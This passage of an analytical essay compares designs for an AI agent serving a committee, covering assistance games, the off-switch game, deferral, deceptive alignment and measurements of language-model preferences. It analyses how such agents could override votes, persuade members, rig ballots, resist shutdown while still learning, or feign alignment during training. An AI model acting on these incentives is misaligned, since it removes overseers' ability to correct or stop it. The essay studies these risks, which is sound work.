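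Models that had the full chat history scored 0.505 out of 1 on requests that depended on a single fact from the chat, and 0.303 on requests where an earlier fact conflicted with a later one. The second kind of request also required combining several facts, which may explain some of the drop. The best system with a separate memory was better at recalling facts than the same model with the full history (0.621 against 0.570), but much worse at using them (0.247 against 0.431). In the trip example, the assistant also had to tell a suggestion from a decision. One member's later message proposed a new departure date, but the right date was still 1 May until the group approved the change.

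## Wanting what the group wants and believing what the group wants

A committee's agent may do A because it wants A for its own sake, because it believes the majority wants A, or because A won the last vote. These three designs behave the same while three of the five members prefer A to B. They behave differently when the majority changes, when votes are hard to hold or unreliable, when people join or leave the committee, and when the agent can influence what the members want.

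### Three designs

For a choice between A and B, each design has its own utility function or rule:

- *The agent with its own preference* gets a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, however anybody votes.
- *The agent with beliefs about the group* gets a utility of 1 if it does what the majority prefers and 0 if it doesn't. If it thinks the majority prefers A with probability $p$, doing A is worth $p$ and doing B is worth $1-p$, so it does A when $p$ is above one half.
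- *The agent bound by the vote* has a rule instead of a utility function: carry out the option that won the latest valid vote.

The agent with beliefs applies a well-known proposal for AI systems in general to a committee. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the proposal as three principles: a robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call the resulting models assistance games. Such an agent treats a vote as evidence of what the members want, while the agent bound by the vote treats it as a command, whatever it reveals about their wishes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws a similar line between assistance games and delegated authority, on the grounds that a mandate is more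 than an inferred preference.

If one of A's supporters moves to B, the agent with its own preference has no reason to switch and has a reason to stop the new majority from getting its way. It might still comply if it expected the committee to replace it otherwise. The agent with beliefs switches as soon as $p$ falls below one half, which may happen before anyone votes. It responds quickly, but a stray remark that lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.45 would change what it does. The agent bound by the vote keeps doing A until the committee votes again. It is slower, but the members can always identify the decision it is following.

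A change of membership has similar effects. Suppose one of A's three supporters leaves and a stranger takes the seat. The remaining four members are split two to two, so the newcomer decides. If the agent with beliefs thinks that 70 percent of people in the newcomer's position prefer A, its confidence drops from near certainty to 70 percent, which gives it a good reason to ask. But this works only if its utility function refers to whoever is currently on the committee. If it refers to the five original members, the agent will go on serving the one who left. The agent bound by the vote also depends on a list of voters, though anybody can read that list and correct it. This agent will follow the old vote until the next one, even though the majority may have changed.

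With three or more options, the agent with beliefs may have nothing to be right or wrong about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. The problem is more severe for a committee whose majorities run in a cycle, because no option is what the majority prefers. The agent's payoff is then undefined until somebody chooses a rule for cycles, such as ranked pairs or the maximal lottery.

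### What a vote is worth

A vote is useful to the agent with beliefs only if the result might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 80 percent confident that the majority prefers A. Doing A at once has an expected payoff of 0.80. A perfectly accurate vote would let it match the majority every time, so if holding the vote reduces the payoff by 0.05, asking first gives 0.95. At 97 percent confidence, doing A at once gives 0.97 and asking still gives 0.95, so the agent doesn't ask. In general, if the agent would otherwise do A and has confidence $p$ that the majority prefers A, a perfect vote raises its expected payoff by $1-p$, before the deduction for holding the vote.

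Real votes contain errors. Members misread the question, or they misreport their wishes to gain an advantage, as people may in multi-principal assistance games. Suppose the recorded result is right 90 percent of the time, whichever option the majority prefers. If the agent was 97 percent confident in A and the vote goes to B, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{result is B}) = \frac{0.97 \times 0.1}{0.97 \times 0.1 + 0.03 \times 0.9} \approx 0.78.$$

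The agent still thinks A is the better bet, so it does A and overrides the vote.

| Confidence in A before the vote | Value of a perfect vote | Value of a vote that is right 90% of the time | Confidence in A if that vote goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0 | 78% |

An agent whose confidence exceeds the vote's accuracy will never change course because of a single result. A second, independent vote for B would lower its confidence from 78 to 29 percent, and the agent would switch. But if both votes used the same confusing question, their errors aren't independent, and the second vote adds little evidence.

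The agent bound by the vote would have done B the first time. Which agent serves the majority better depends on whether the other agent's confidence is justified. If it is right in 97 of every 100 such cases, ignoring the vote matches the majority 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for following it. If it is right in only 75, following the vote is much better. The committee can't settle this by asking the agent, because it reports 97 percent confidence either way. Members who see the agent do A after a vote for B also can't easily tell whether it corrected an error or wanted A all along.

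The agent bound by the vote does worse than the agent with beliefs when votes are accurate but carry a penalty. Suppose there are a hundred decisions, each worth 1 point if correct, and the agent with beliefs is 97 percent confident about ninety of them and 80 percent confident about the other ten. If it calls a perfect vote on only those ten, losing 0.05 points per vote, its expected total is 96.8. An agent that must call a vote every time gets 95, slightly less than the 95.3 the agent with beliefs would expect if it never asked. A committee can limit this loss by writing exceptions into the rule, such as requiring votes only on purchases above a certain price.

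An agent with its own preference for A would give up nothing to learn what the majority wants, but it might give up something to prevent a vote. If a vote has a 20 percent chance of leading the committee to force a change to B, preventing the vote is worth up to 0.2 to the agent.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two robots that serve one person, who sometimes gives mistaken orders. One robot always obeys. The other uses all the orders so far to infer the person's preferences, then acts on those preferences. With a correct model of the person, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average in every round as the obedient one, and any advantage comes from the orders it disobeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions, an inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned,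 until it followed only the orders that were right.

A wrong model can turn that advantage into a loss. An agent that values reports only in proportion to their length will ignore repeated requests for a medium one because, like the linear reward, it can never put a medium one first. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. They recommend erring towards obedience, which favours models with too many features over models with too few. This is a reason for a committee to bind the agent to the vote until its predictions have a good record.

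Agents can also learn from experience when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets an agent choose at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. In a small grid world with patches of lava, the human did not know the goal and corrected the agent with random moves that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any violations. The same approach reduced safety violations by 30-billion-parameter language models in simulated office and household tasks. However, the rewards in these experiments penalised danger, and avoiding lava is easier to score than matching a majority because people agree on where the lava is.

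### Changing what the members want

The agent with beliefs can raise its payoff by finding out what the majority wants or by changing what the majority wants. Suppose again that it is 80 percent confident that the majority wants A, and that a perfect vote would reduce its payoff by 0.05. If a persuasive message would guarantee a majority for A and reduce the payoff by 0.03, the agent gets 0.97 by persuading and 0.95 by asking. The incentive to persuade exists even when the agent knows that the majority prefers B. If carrying out B reduces the payoff by 0.3 and carrying out A does not reduce it, the agent gets 0.7 by doing B. It gets 0.9 if it first talks the members into A, which reduces the payoff by 0.1.

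In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises this worry about an assistant whose proposals may change its user's preferences. Neth adds that an agent could have this incentive even if it always let people switch it off. An agent that handles membership could get the same benefit by recommending applicants whose votes are easy to predict. The agent with its own preference has a more direct motive, because every member it wins over to A is one fewer who might try to stop it.

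A designer could base the agent's payoff on what the majority wanted before the agent acted. This removes the reward for persuasion, but the agent will ignore members who change their minds for good reasons. The payoff could instead depend on what members would want without the agent's influence. That is closer to the aim but harder to estimate, and useful information from the agent also counts as influence. Simple prohibitions may work better in practice. For example, the committee could let its agent answer factual questions before a vote but not send unrequested arguments, and it could have someone other than the agent choose new members.

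Tampering with the vote is a separate problem. An agent that treats votes as evidence learns nothing by rigging one. If it is 80 percent confident in A and forces the result to be A, its confidence stays at 80 percent because it knows it caused the result. But if a designer tries to build the agent bound by the vote by giving it a utility of 1 for matching the recorded result, rigging the vote raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 1. Designers therefore have reason to make the vote a rule the agent follows rather than a score it maximises, and to protect the ballot box from the agent as well as from the members.

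*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general form of the problem. If an agent updates its values as information comes in, and can influence which information arrives, its present values may give it a motive to favour some future values over others.

### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for giving an agent uncertain beliefs is that uncertainty gives it a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) makes the argument with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows $U$, can approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is always the human's utility.

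A rational human approves when $U$ is at least 0 and refuses otherwise, so waiting yields $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as stopping. Taking averages over the robot's beliefs therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If acting looks worthwhile on average, the difference between them is

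$$\Pr(U<0) \times \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],$$

the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm that the human would prevent. If the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

Neth works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the game. A robot can book Alice an expensive hotel, and it estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the robot has only a slight reason to ask.

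The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. If the robot thinks the off switch goes off at random, waiting can never beat the better of acting and stopping. A robot that is sure of $U$ also gains nothing by waiting, because it has nothing to learn, and if it thinks the human might decide wrongly, it does better not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

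For a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they find that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human approves, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly approval responds to the action's real value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and responsive approval both make waiting more attractive. The last term is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot at random.

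Designers can't simply add uncertainty to strengthen the incentive. If the evidence justifies 97 percent confidence but a designer forces the agent to act as though it were 80 percent confident, the agent will give up 0.05 for votes worth 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

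Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They treat a human who errs as a rational player with reversed preferences, so a robot that only wants to help can still find itself in a conflict. Suppose the action is good with probability $p$, with an average benefit of $g$ if it is good and an average harm of $h$ if it is bad. If the human decides wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in both cases, waiting is better than acting when

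$$(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)\,h > p\,\varepsilon\, g.$$

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. In the second hotel example, $p$ is 0.9, $g$ is 45 and $h$ is 5, so the robot stops asking once the error rate passes about 1.2 percent. Neth uses this case to show that a small error rate is enough to overturn the result. Even if errors are rarer, a robot that starts out more confident will still book without asking.

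Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the original argument treats as nearly the same. A robot that defers is committed to the human's answer, while one that learns hears the answer and then decides for itself. With a 2 percent error rate, deferring in the hotel example is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the robot will book whatever Alice replies. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average, which supports listening to the human but not committing to obey. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it, and exact updating is in general too hard to compute.

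Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to later work. Their argument for deferring extends to a committee only if the agent's utility function is about what the majority wants. Suppose the payoff is 1 for an action the majority wants, −1 for one it opposes and 0 for doing nothing, and an accurate vote replaces the rational human. If the agent is 80 percent confident that the majority wants an action, acting is worth 0.6 and waiting for the vote is worth 0.8. The argument fails if the payoff is the members' total utility. In the earlier example, where switching to B would hurt three members a little and help two a lot, such an agent would regard the majority's vote for A as a mistake.

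### When the agent has learned all it can

The incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as a basic flaw in the approach. An agent that doubts its understanding of people can study them until it has learned all it can. It then has no further reason to defer and acts on whatever it has concluded.

The prospect of learning can undermine deference well before then. Suppose the committee's agent is 80 percent confident in A, and the members decide to switch it off and use a simpler tool that will match the majority 85 percent of the time. If the agent's only alternative is to act on its present beliefs, it should accept the replacement, because the tool is more likely to be right. But the agent could also avoid being switched off, watch the members for another week until it is 99 percent confident,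 and then act. Waiting would give it a 99 percent chance of matching the majority, so it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

Arbital discusses a fix in which the designer makes the agent believe that observation can't settle its doubts about what people want. This would remove the agent's reason to defer, because it defers only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on what they really want. If it does think so, it can learn what they want by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

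The example is odd for an agent that is supposed to follow the majority, because the majority has just decided to switch it off. If the agent's utility function covers that decision too, resisting scores 0. The objection is therefore strongest when the designer has defined the majority's wishes slightly wrongly. Suppose the definition is what members would vote for if they were fully informed, and the agent's model of an informed member is biased. The agent may conclude that informed members would want it to keep running. More evidence won't correct this, because the agent would only learn more about the wrong target. By the same reasoning, it would resist an attempt to repair the definition.

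Astral Codex Ten records an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute had put forward the objection. Russell replied that replacing a list of human values with a procedure for learning them is progress, just as writing down a method for finding square roots is progress over guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that this helps people build an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it. But he didn't think it helps them build one they can stop, because an agent that has learned the wrong values from a faulty procedure will still act on them. Russell also maintained that the agent would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original game, since it starts with weak assumptions and becomes confident only gradually. Gradual learning gives people time to notice a faulty definition, but the agent may not defer to them once it has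 finished learning.

Majority preference has one feature that slows the fading. It keeps changing, so an agent can't learn it once and for all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that the majority moves to the other option. An agent that was certain of A at the last vote has a confidence after $n$ months of

$$p_n = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^n.$$

After six months this is 94 percent, and a perfect vote that costs 0.05 is worth holding again, even if the agent considers only the current decision. The agent therefore starts deferring again without anyone adding artificial doubt. It would defer less if it found an easier way to track opinion, such as reading the members' messages, and its deference does not correct a faulty definition.

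Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) grants that an agent has a reason to preserve its off switch if its doubts are well founded and it correctly models humans as the source of its objective. It also points to a proposal by Elliott Thornley that doesn't require the agent to doubt its objective. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences. It prefers neither a longer run nor a shorter one, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay a shutdown. This could make it safe to switch the agent off, but it wouldn't make the agent follow the majority while it is running. The deference of the agent bound by the vote doesn't fade either, because it never depended on doubt. The drawback for the committee is that this agent carries out mistaken votes along with correct ones.

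### Whose beliefs about the consequences

Even an agent that knew everyone's wishes perfectly could do things that nobody would approve. Abram Demski argues for this in *Policy Alignment*, an essay that first called its proposal "policy approval". An agent that has learned people's utility function usually combines it with its own beliefs about what each action will lead to. Demski proposes that it should use people's beliefs as well:

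$$\text{serving their utilities: } \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U_{\text{people}} \mid a], \qquad \text{doing what they would approve: } \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[U_{\text{people}} \mid a].$$

Suppose all five members of the committee value a plan at 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. The agent thinks the plan has a 90 percent chance of working, which gives it an expected value of 8. The members think it has a 20 percent chance, which gives it an expected value of −6. There is no time to test who is right. An agent that uses the members' utilities but its own beliefs would go ahead even though all five object, while an agent that does what they would approve would hold back.

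Demski adds that people's choices may not be enough to distinguish their beliefs from their wishes. Someone who never prepares for floods may think that floods are unlikely or may not care much about flood damage. An agent has to make this distinction if it tries to keep people's wishes and discard their beliefs, but not if it predicts what they would approve.

In the discussion after the essay, a critic objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner, who doesn't know this, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the owner's approval applies to general policies as well as single purchases. An owner who thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries will approve a policy of buying tickets whenever it is sure, while an owner with good reason to think it unreliable has no reason to want the ticket. The critic concluded that optimising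 even the correct utility function is hard. Demski partly agreed, because acting on any utility function requires a prior that may be wrong.

One difficulty with the proposal is that people's beliefs are often poor, though they may approve of an agent that uses better methods than their own. The agent also needs its own beliefs to estimate what people would approve, and those may be wrong too. Demski considers this less dangerous, because if the agent can see that people strongly oppose a plan, it won't carry it out. And nothing guarantees that people would approve of being able to correct the agent in every case.

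An AI that defers to the majority therefore needs a more exact definition of "what the majority prefers". Suppose all five members want a report finished by Friday. Three think the old software is faster, two think the new software is, and the agent knows that the two are right. An agent rewarded for doing what the majority would vote for uses the old software, while one rewarded for achieving what the majority wants uses the new. If there is time, the agent should tell the members what it knows and let them vote again. Standard assistance games leave this step out. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) observes that these games model the AI's uncertainty about what the human wants but not what the AI knows and the human doesn't, and it proposes a game with both.

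### Desire and belief in philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about whether wanting something can consist of believing that it is good. Their debate is about human motivation, but extending it to an agent that follows a majority clarifies what the agent with beliefs has in place of a preference for A.

According to a view that goes back to David Hume, desires move people to act, and beliefs only show them how to get what they desire. Some opponents hold that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as they believe it to be good. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis turned this into an equation and set out to refute it. Write $V(A)$ for how strongly a person desires that A be true, and $P(\text{A is good})$ for their degree of belief that it would be good. The thesis, which Lewis called desire as belief, is

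$$V(A) = P(\text{A is good}).$$

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the simpler refutation that Lewis published in 1996. If the equation holds for every rational person, it must still hold after someone learns that A is true. Lewis assumed that learning this doesn't change how desirable A is. It follows that A's truth and A's goodness must be independent, so that

$$P(\text{A is good}) = P(\text{A is good} \mid A).$$

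But ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose a person thinks A has an even chance of being true and an even chance of being good, and that the two are unrelated. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of one quarter. A reliable friend now says that A is true, or good, or both. This rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. The probability that A is good is now two thirds, but the probability that A is good given that it is true is still one half. The person's desire for A would have to equal both numbers.

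In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) offers a solution that keeps desire and belief closely connected. He argues that a rational person's desire for something should equal its expected goodness, which is the average of its possible degrees of goodness weighted by how likely each is. This view is consistent with decision theory, and both followers and opponents of Hume can accept it.

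*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) supports Broome's version and rejects Lewis's argument at its second step. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be very excited to learn that they will. Desirability therefore changes as people learn, contrary to Lewis's assumption. The simple equation is still false for another reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann. Under the equation, your desire to save her must be close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but no probability can exceed 1, while expected goodness can.

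Hájek and Pettit found another gap in the proof. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same claim before and after a person's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on the person's state of mind, as it does in several theories of ethics, the claim can change with the beliefs and the equation can still hold. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because a claim that shifts like this needn't have anything to do with objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that not all opponents of Hume need goodness to be objective.

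The argument extends to majorities if "good" means "what the majority prefers". If the agent's payoff is 1 for doing what the majority prefers and 0 otherwise, the value of doing A equals the agent's degree of belief that the majority prefers A. This looks just like the thesis that Lewis attacked, but only because of those particular payoffs. If the agent makes two decisions and is 97 percent confident about each, the pair is worth 1.94, which is too high to be a probability. The agent's valuation of its options therefore follows Broome's rule.

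The agent is also closer to Hume's picture than its name suggests. It has one lasting desire, to match the majority, and beliefs about how to do so. The agent with its own preference has a lasting desire for A instead. Better information about the members will change which option the first agent pursues, but the second can use it only to work out who might get in the way.

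## Telling the two kinds of agent apart in trained models

Developers train a language model until it behaves well, rather than writing a utility function into it. An agent that wants A for itself can behave just as well in training as one that believes the majority wants A. Watching the agent afterwards may not reveal which kind it is.

### Absorbed goals and represented goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines trained models that search for plans that score well by an internal standard. That standard can differ from the one used to select models in training, such as average reward, as long as it led to good scores there. In the paper's example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference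 shows only when it meets a blue door. The same problem arises for a committee's agent if a majority preferred A throughout its training, because an agent that aims for A earns the same reward as one that aims to follow the majority.

Hubinger and colleagues expect that long and varied training will eventually give the model full information about the training goal. They distinguish three ways this can happen:

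- *Internalisation:* training changes the model's own objective until it matches the training goal.
- *Pointing:* the model learns what the training goal is, as a fact about the world, and its objective becomes to do whatever that fact implies. They call this corrigible alignment.
- *Deception:* the model learns the same fact but keeps a different objective, and pursues the training goal only so that training won't change it.

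Internalisation saves time, because the model doesn't have to work out the goal before acting on it. Pointing and deception save space, because the model can look up details of the goal in its surroundings. For a committee the saving could be large, because an instruction to find out what most members want is much shorter than a list of what five people want on a thousand questions. A model may also learn to describe the goal faster than training can rewrite its objective, which favours pointing or deception.

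Pointing also has a problem, because the model needs a good picture of the goal before its objective can point to it, and by then it may already have started to deceive. It would then already behave as training rewards, leaving little for training to correct. Hubinger and colleagues think deception requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. They imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can reach B on the remaining three.

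These arguments suggest which way training might lean but don't measure how far, and Hubinger and colleagues call part of the analysis speculative. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, later wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones. Good behaviour in current models is compatible with all three outcomes.

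"Pointing to" a goal is also vague. During training, an objective could point to what the committee's majority wants, what the data labellers wanted, or what the reward model scores highly. All three lead to the same actions until the committee changes its mind, when only the first changes too. It is also unclear what it means for a model's objective to match the training goal, since training ranks whole models and the model ranks plans. A developer could check whether the model's plans would earn full reward in every situation, but would first have to decide which situations count, including ones that never came up in training.

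Internalisation is similarly ambiguous. A model that fully internalises the goal "do what the current majority wants" has beliefs about the group, because it needs them to pursue that goal. But if the goal is a high score from a reward model fitted to last year's votes, a model that internalises it has its own preference for whatever won last year. For the committee, whether the model internalised the goal matters less than whether the goal refers to the group or only to the options the group once chose.

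### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all its reasoning errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

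$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose an agent does A when most of the committee wants A. Two explanations fit:

- It wants to please the majority, and it picks the best option for that purpose.
- It wants to thwart the majority, and it always mistakenly picks the worst option for that purpose.

The two explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy.

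Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly more complex. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and acts by reflex is about as simple as any can be. They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it has to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

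The result was about inferring what humans want, but the proof applies equally to a trained model. In practice, people rule out absurd explanations by assuming that others are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions can't come from observation alone.

Their poker example is closer to the committee's problem, because the two explanations involve different beliefs. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she decides to call his bet. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will probably win. An observer could find out which explanation is right by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly, a developer can tell the agent what the majority now wants and see what the agent does.

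### New facts, retraining and looking inside

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains why giving an agent new facts and retraining it test different things. It describes a hypothetical brain-like AI in which one learning process updates beliefs from observations and another updates desires from rewards. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, whereas someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a new desire.

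Suppose the committee's agent reads a reliable report that the majority has moved from A to B. Without retraining, only its beliefs should change. That is enough to make the agent switch to B if it was doing A because it believed the majority wanted A, but not if it prefers A itself. A model that keeps doing A may have misunderstood the report, so the developer should also ask it to predict the next vote. If it predicts B and still does A, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

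Retraining is harder to interpret because both kinds of agent will end up doing B if the developer rewards it enough. The developer can then put the agent to work for a different committee that prefers A. An agent that has learned to want B will still favour B, while one that follows majorities will do A. Language models also lack the essay's clean separation between beliefs and desires, since training adjusts a single set of weights that holds whatever beliefs and desires the model has. An agent that wants to keep its desires may also avoid experiences that would change them, as some people never try cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted.

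Looking inside the model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to translate another's internal activity into text, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that text. The method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without mentioning this. Automated auditors equipped with the method were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than auditors without it. But training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the text is a faithful explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn that a variable called "chance of winning" in an agent's program is informative only if it actually represents the chance of winning.

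Finding a representation of the majority's wishes inside an agent wouldn't show that the agent aims to satisfy them. A deceptive agent also needs this representation, as does an agent that has its own preference and wants to predict who will oppose it. A more informative experiment would change the representation from "the majority wants A" to "the majority wants B" and check whether the agent's action changes. A change in action still wouldn't rule out deception, because a deceptive agent might switch to B while it thought training could still modify it.

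The model's written reasoning is easier to use as evidence, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. An agent could therefore weigh its own preference against the majority's without mentioning it in the text.

### Measuring preferences in language models

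In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer by making them choose between possible events. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented the events in both orders.

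They then fitted utilities with a version of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues had used for Moral Machine voters. This version gives each event an average utility $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$, to allow for inconsistent answers:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

If two events' averages differ by 1, raising both variances from 0.5 to 2 lowers the better event's chance from 84 to 69 percent.

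More capable models had more coherent preferences. Their answers were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their other choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

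Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the coherence of language models' preferences that the models have value systems of their own. But coherence doesn't show which kind of agent a model is. A model that answered every question by estimating what most people want would also look coherent, because majority preferences rarely form cycles in large electorates whose members share even a slight leaning. The study's questions mention no group, so they don't test whether the answers would change if a group's wishes changed.

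One of their tests comes closer to telling the two kinds of agent apart. They described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other events. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. An agent with its own preferences should respond this way, but so might an agent with beliefs about the group, since the descriptions gave no sign that the group had changed its mind too. The test measured stated preferences about future changes and did not show that any model resists retraining.

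### Replacing a model's preferences with an assembly's

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people who meet to settle a public question. They simulated the assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans for each question. Each citizen's age, occupation, income and other details came from census data, while party affiliation was assigned at random. Each simulated citizen voted separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the citizens had.

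On 2,550 questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. This is a large improvement, but the test questions were probably new pairs of events that had already appeared in training, because the experiment used 373 events and each appeared about 55 times on average in the 10,196 training questions. The simulated citizens also didn't deliberate, and their votes are a language model's predictions of what Americans would say.

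The larger problem for majority deference is that the questions don't mention the assembly, so the smaller model has no reason to learn that its answers should depend on what the citizens think. If the citizens changed their minds, it would presumably go on giving the old answers until someone retrained it. The method therefore seems more likely to produce an agent with its own preference, copied from a majority, than an agent with beliefs about the group. The model also learns the size of each majority, so if four citizens choose A and two choose B, a perfectly trained model will pick B a third of the time when it samples its answers at random.

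### Preferences that change with the wording

A measured preference means little if it depends on how someone asks. Sclar and colleagues had found that language models are sensitive to trivial details of formatting, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked their questions in six other languages, with typing errors, with different wording, with relabelled options and after long passages of computer code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

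Utilities can be highly correlated across wordings even when close decisions are often reversed. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each event's utility at random by about 0.2. The correlation between two wordings will be 0.96, but two events whose real utilities differ by 0.1 will come out in the wrong order 36 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' list included an asteroid disaster and a kayak, and a model can rank those two consistently without being consistent about a committee's ordinary choices.

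The order of the options also mattered when a model had no strong preference. In those cases, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever event was labeled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labeled "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to pick one option, and averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. But a deployed agent usually sees a question once, in one order, so the label could determine what it does.

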